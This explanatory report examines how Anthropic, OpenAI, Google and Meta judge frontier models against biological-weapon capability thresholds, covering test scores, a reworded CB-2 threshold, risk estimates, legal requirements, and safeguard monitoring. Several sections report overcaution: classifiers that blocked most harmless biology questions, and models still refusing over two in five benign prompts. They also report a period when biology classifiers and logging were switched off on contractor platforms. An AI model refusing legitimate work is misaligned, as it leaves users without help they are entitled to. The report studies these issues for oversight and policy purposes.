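Anthropic set a score in advance for each of its automated CB-1 tests, above which it would consider the result notable.

| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks for agents | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| DNA design | All criteria met for 10 of 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |

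The model reached the mark on two of the three tests, though on one of them it only just reached it on the first task. Anthropic distrusts the grading of the third test. In the system card's summary, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed section, it says more cautiously that nobody can be fully confident about this threshold, that the test results mean the model "may" cross it, and that it has treated earlier, weaker models as having crossed it as a precaution. There, Anthropic is closer to saying that it can't rule the capability out than that it has shown it.

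Mythos 5.1 was judged not to have reached CB-2, despite high scores on two automated tests. One test asks models to analyse measurements of RNA sequences and design better sequences. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of skilled human participants on design and the 90th on prediction. The other test asks models to predict whether modified shells of a harmless virus will assemble, and Mythos 5.1 outperformed a specialised protein model used without any refinement. Anthropic had described both tests as necessary but insufficient, meaning that a poor score would have counted strongly against CB-2, while a good one left the decision to human experts.

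The biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Anthropic based its decision on four weaknesses:

- The model recombined published work well but rarely had a new idea.
- It accepted whatever framing the user supplied and missed how errors build up over a long project.
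- It sometimes misreported what a real paper had found.
- It gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses, and plans that ignored stated limits on space or staff.

One result counts somewhat against this conclusion. In the 16-hour planning exercise, which asked for a defence against an engineered crop disease, two teams included plant specialists and three had only general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The exercise suggests that the model can already stand in for ordinary specialists. It doesn't show that the model meets CB-2, because the specialists weren't world-leading and the task was defensive. Whether the model meets CB-2 depends on how much better world-leading specialists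 are than ordinary ones.

The decision thus rests on the opinions of a few people, including only three chemistry experts, who disagreed. Randomised trials with experts would help, though those published so far end with a written plan. Anthropic reports no independent review of its CB-2 conclusion.

It still gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as its predecessor, Mythos 5, which also fell short of CB-2. An error in the judgement would therefore matter less than if the safeguards had depended entirely on the CB-2 classification.

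### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic doesn't repeat the whole process for every model. For Opus 4.8, it ran only automated tests and skipped expert probing and human trials, because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which had already fallen short of CB-2. This reasoning is sound if Mythos Preview was judged correctly, but an error in that judgment would carry over to every model compared with it.

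CB-1 no longer distinguishes much between Anthropic's new models, since the company also treats Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 as having reached it. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1.

Anthropic again concluded that its latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. One judgement covers both because they are again one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms.

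In evidence that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the plans made with Mythos 5.2 in another 16-hour exercise would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The lower figure for Opus 5.5 also supports the view that it falls short of CB-2, since a model that helps less than Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to have crossed a threshold that Mythos 5.2 did not.

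Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about seven times faster. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace an expert, and a large gain in speed doesn't settle that. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't said what score would have changed it. Unless such a score is stated, small improvements could take models well past the danger point without any single release appearing to cross it.

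### The new wording of CB-2

The CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to develop new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page from a service that tracks changes to company policies, notes that the old version was concerned with moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the threshold now, a model has to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The new wording appeared in the system card for Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and the August 2026 Risk Report was the first of Anthropic's periodic risk reports to record the change.

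Anthropic calls this "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It says its reasons for finding past models below the old threshold would also put them below the new one. That is plausible for the models it had released by then. In June, Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

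According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report likewise says that Anthropic's models may give relevant actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Significant uplift sounds much like significant help, so the old wording, read literally, might well have covered Mythos 5. Anthropic may always have meant something narrower, but outsiders can't verify what it intended.

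Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers a model replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one, since a model might instead make existing experts much faster. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic said it was uncertain how much a model might speed up such experts.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Capability thresholds were originally meant to commit a developer in advance to a response if its model reached a certain level. Mowshowitz no longer expects any leading developer to keep such promises literally. The developer will probably change the threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and will probably treat a model that looks dangerous as having crossed even if it technically stays below.

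Anthropic expanded the safeguards for Mythos 5 without applying the CB-2 label, which fits the second prediction. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions, and accepts that a developer should sometimes relax a rule that proves too strict. He objects to changing rules too readily, particularly when a release is imminent and everyone involved has a reason to find the new rule more sensible.

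Anthropic's reply that it only clarified the threshold would be easier to accept if someone else had examined it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request an outside review of the risk reports, but The Next Web reports that the Trust hasn't done so.

### From a threshold to a level of risk

Anthropic also tries to estimate the risk itself. In Mowshowitz's account of the August report, a catastrophe with a new weapon requires three things. Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. For one actor, that gives

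- low estimate: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005
- high estimate: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002

With ten such actors, the risk per decade would be between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50. These are the extremes Mowshowitz quotes from the report. The high estimate is 400 times the low one. Capability tests are mainly relevant to the second of the three numbers.

Mowshowitz thinks several of the numbers are too low, especially the chance of use or accidental release. The steps also affect one another, because a government is more likely to attempt something if AI has made it more likely to succeed. If AI doubled both chances in the high estimate, the risk would quadruple from 2% to about 8% per decade. Even 2% would be a very serious risk for a pandemic worse than COVID-19. Anthropic rates the overall risk in this area as low but not negligible, a rating that needs to be considered together with the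 size of the harm.

### What caution costs

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier kept it from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model (Opus 5 in the later version of the system). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the block, which sometimes interrupted users' work.

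A simple rule shows why a developer might accept this. Blocking a request is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the request is dangerous, H is the harm from answering a dangerous one, and C is the cost of blocking a legitimate one. If H is a million times C, the developer should block whenever more than about one request in a million is dangerous. Few biology questions would pass if the classifier couldn't tell them apart. A better classifier can give a question about a blood test a much lower p than a question about altering a virus, and passing blocked requests to another model reduces C because the user still gets an answer.

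On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new classifier that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now get through.

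Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Much of this work is hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack. For example, people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic says the alternative to broad blocking was delaying the whole model by weeks or months, which would have kept it from programmers and others with no interest in biology.

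The 85% figure is a better measure of convenience than of safety. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it misses.

### How OpenAI, Google and Meta decide

OpenAI rates its best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in biology but not Critical, which puts it in much the same position as Anthropic's best model. The two companies' upper thresholds differ, because a model could reach Critical by enabling an expert, while Anthropic's CB-2 requires it to replace one. A model that was very useful, but only to specialists, might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's.

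Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds an alert below each danger level to give the company time to prepare. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge to set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company added safeguards as a precaution. Neither this decision nor Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 required the company to show that its model was dangerous.

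Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, starts with catastrophic outcomes and bases decisions on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. If it would, Meta says it will stop development. If the model would give significant uplift but not be enough by itself, Meta says it will keep the model inside the company until it has reduced the risk. These responses are stricter than adding a classifier, but "uniquely enable" is a high threshold, and a company can more easily promise a drastic response to a result it expects to be rare.

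Because the thresholds differ, "below the highest threshold" doesn't mean the same thing at each company. A buyer or regulator would learn more from every model's results on the same tests.

### Why decisions need revisiting

A system card describes a model's safeguards at about the time of release, but developers keep adjusting those safeguards afterwards. SecureBio now runs its refusal test, BioTIER, regularly on models from ten developers. The test has 542 prompts in three risk tiers. Models should refuse 398 of them when the request comes from an ordinary user, and answer the other 144.

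Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of benign prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% (about 54 prompts) to 56.7% (about 82). Its refusal rate on the hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. SecureBio traced the change to fewer blocks by the system around the model, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had continued to reduce false alarms. This result is better evidence that a developer can loosen a safeguard without letting hazardous requests through than the 85% figure is, because an outside group measured responses to both benign and hazardous prompts. However, the model failed to answer more than two in five benign prompts even after the change.

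Other models moved in less welcome or less expected directions:

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, earlier | Hazardous prompts refused, later |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 88.5% | about 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 74% |

For Grok 4.7, the fall means that the model refused roughly 34 fewer hazardous prompts within about a month. Gemini's refusals also changed, from polite deflections by the model to outright blocks by a classifier. The launch figures were no longer accurate for either model.

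Developers also discover that safeguards never worked as they had assumed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging. Many of the outside firms that hired the contractors couldn't have screened out even a low-skilled attacker.

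When Anthropic searched the transcripts, a model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, partly because one gap in classifier coverage makes others more likely. No test of the model's capabilities could have found this gap. SecureBio caught GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals by testing the model, but finding where classifiers are switched off requires an audit of the company's systems.

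Real attempts at misuse are another reason to reassess the risk. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026)). Such cases can show which steps people ask for help with, but only among the people the company catches.

### What the law requires

Until recently, developers could decide whether to have a safety framework. Several laws now require one, or require much of what it would contain. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test those models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale.

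Among US state laws, California's SB 53 came first, in January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes New York's version, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (from the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) covers the Illinois law. The only federal measure is a voluntary agreement, the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had accepted deadlines under it.

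| | Dates | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
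| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signed 29 September 2026 | Safety team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

None of these rules limits how capable a model may be in biology. Developers choose their own thresholds, but California requires large developers to publish and explain any important change to their framework within 30 days. Anthropic has a separate compliance document for California and the EU, with tiers that correspond to CB-1 and CB-2. A regulator can therefore ask whether the company followed its own rules, but can't easily object that they are too lenient. The Illinois audits should add an outside check, but not for at least another year.

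### How far the laws reach biological design tools

The rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois don't cover most makers of biological design tools. The EU's duties and its Code of Practice apply only to general-purpose models. California's law also covers only models built for a wide range of tasks, and only if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations, over 30,000 times as many as AlphaFold 2 needed. New York's main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Illinois's audits are also aimed at large frontier developers, so neither applies to a university laboratory.

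The White House accord comes closest, though unintentionally, because its requirements apply to companies, and Google, Meta and Nvidia have all built or helped to build biological models. These companies' new safety teams and auditors could examine the models, but the accord doesn't bind the many academic groups that make most biological design tools.

Changing the computing threshold wouldn't be enough to include biological design tools from small laboratories. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a US law (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on capability. But a small laboratory with a very capable design tool would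 still be exempt because its AI revenue and research spending would be too low.

The EU and California rules reach biological design tools indirectly, through the language models that operate them. A developer covered by either set of rules has to consider whether its model could help someone cause a biological catastrophe, and an agent that can run a protein design program is part of that risk. The developer can block such requests on its own service, but it can't prevent a skilled person from downloading the same program and running it without an agent.
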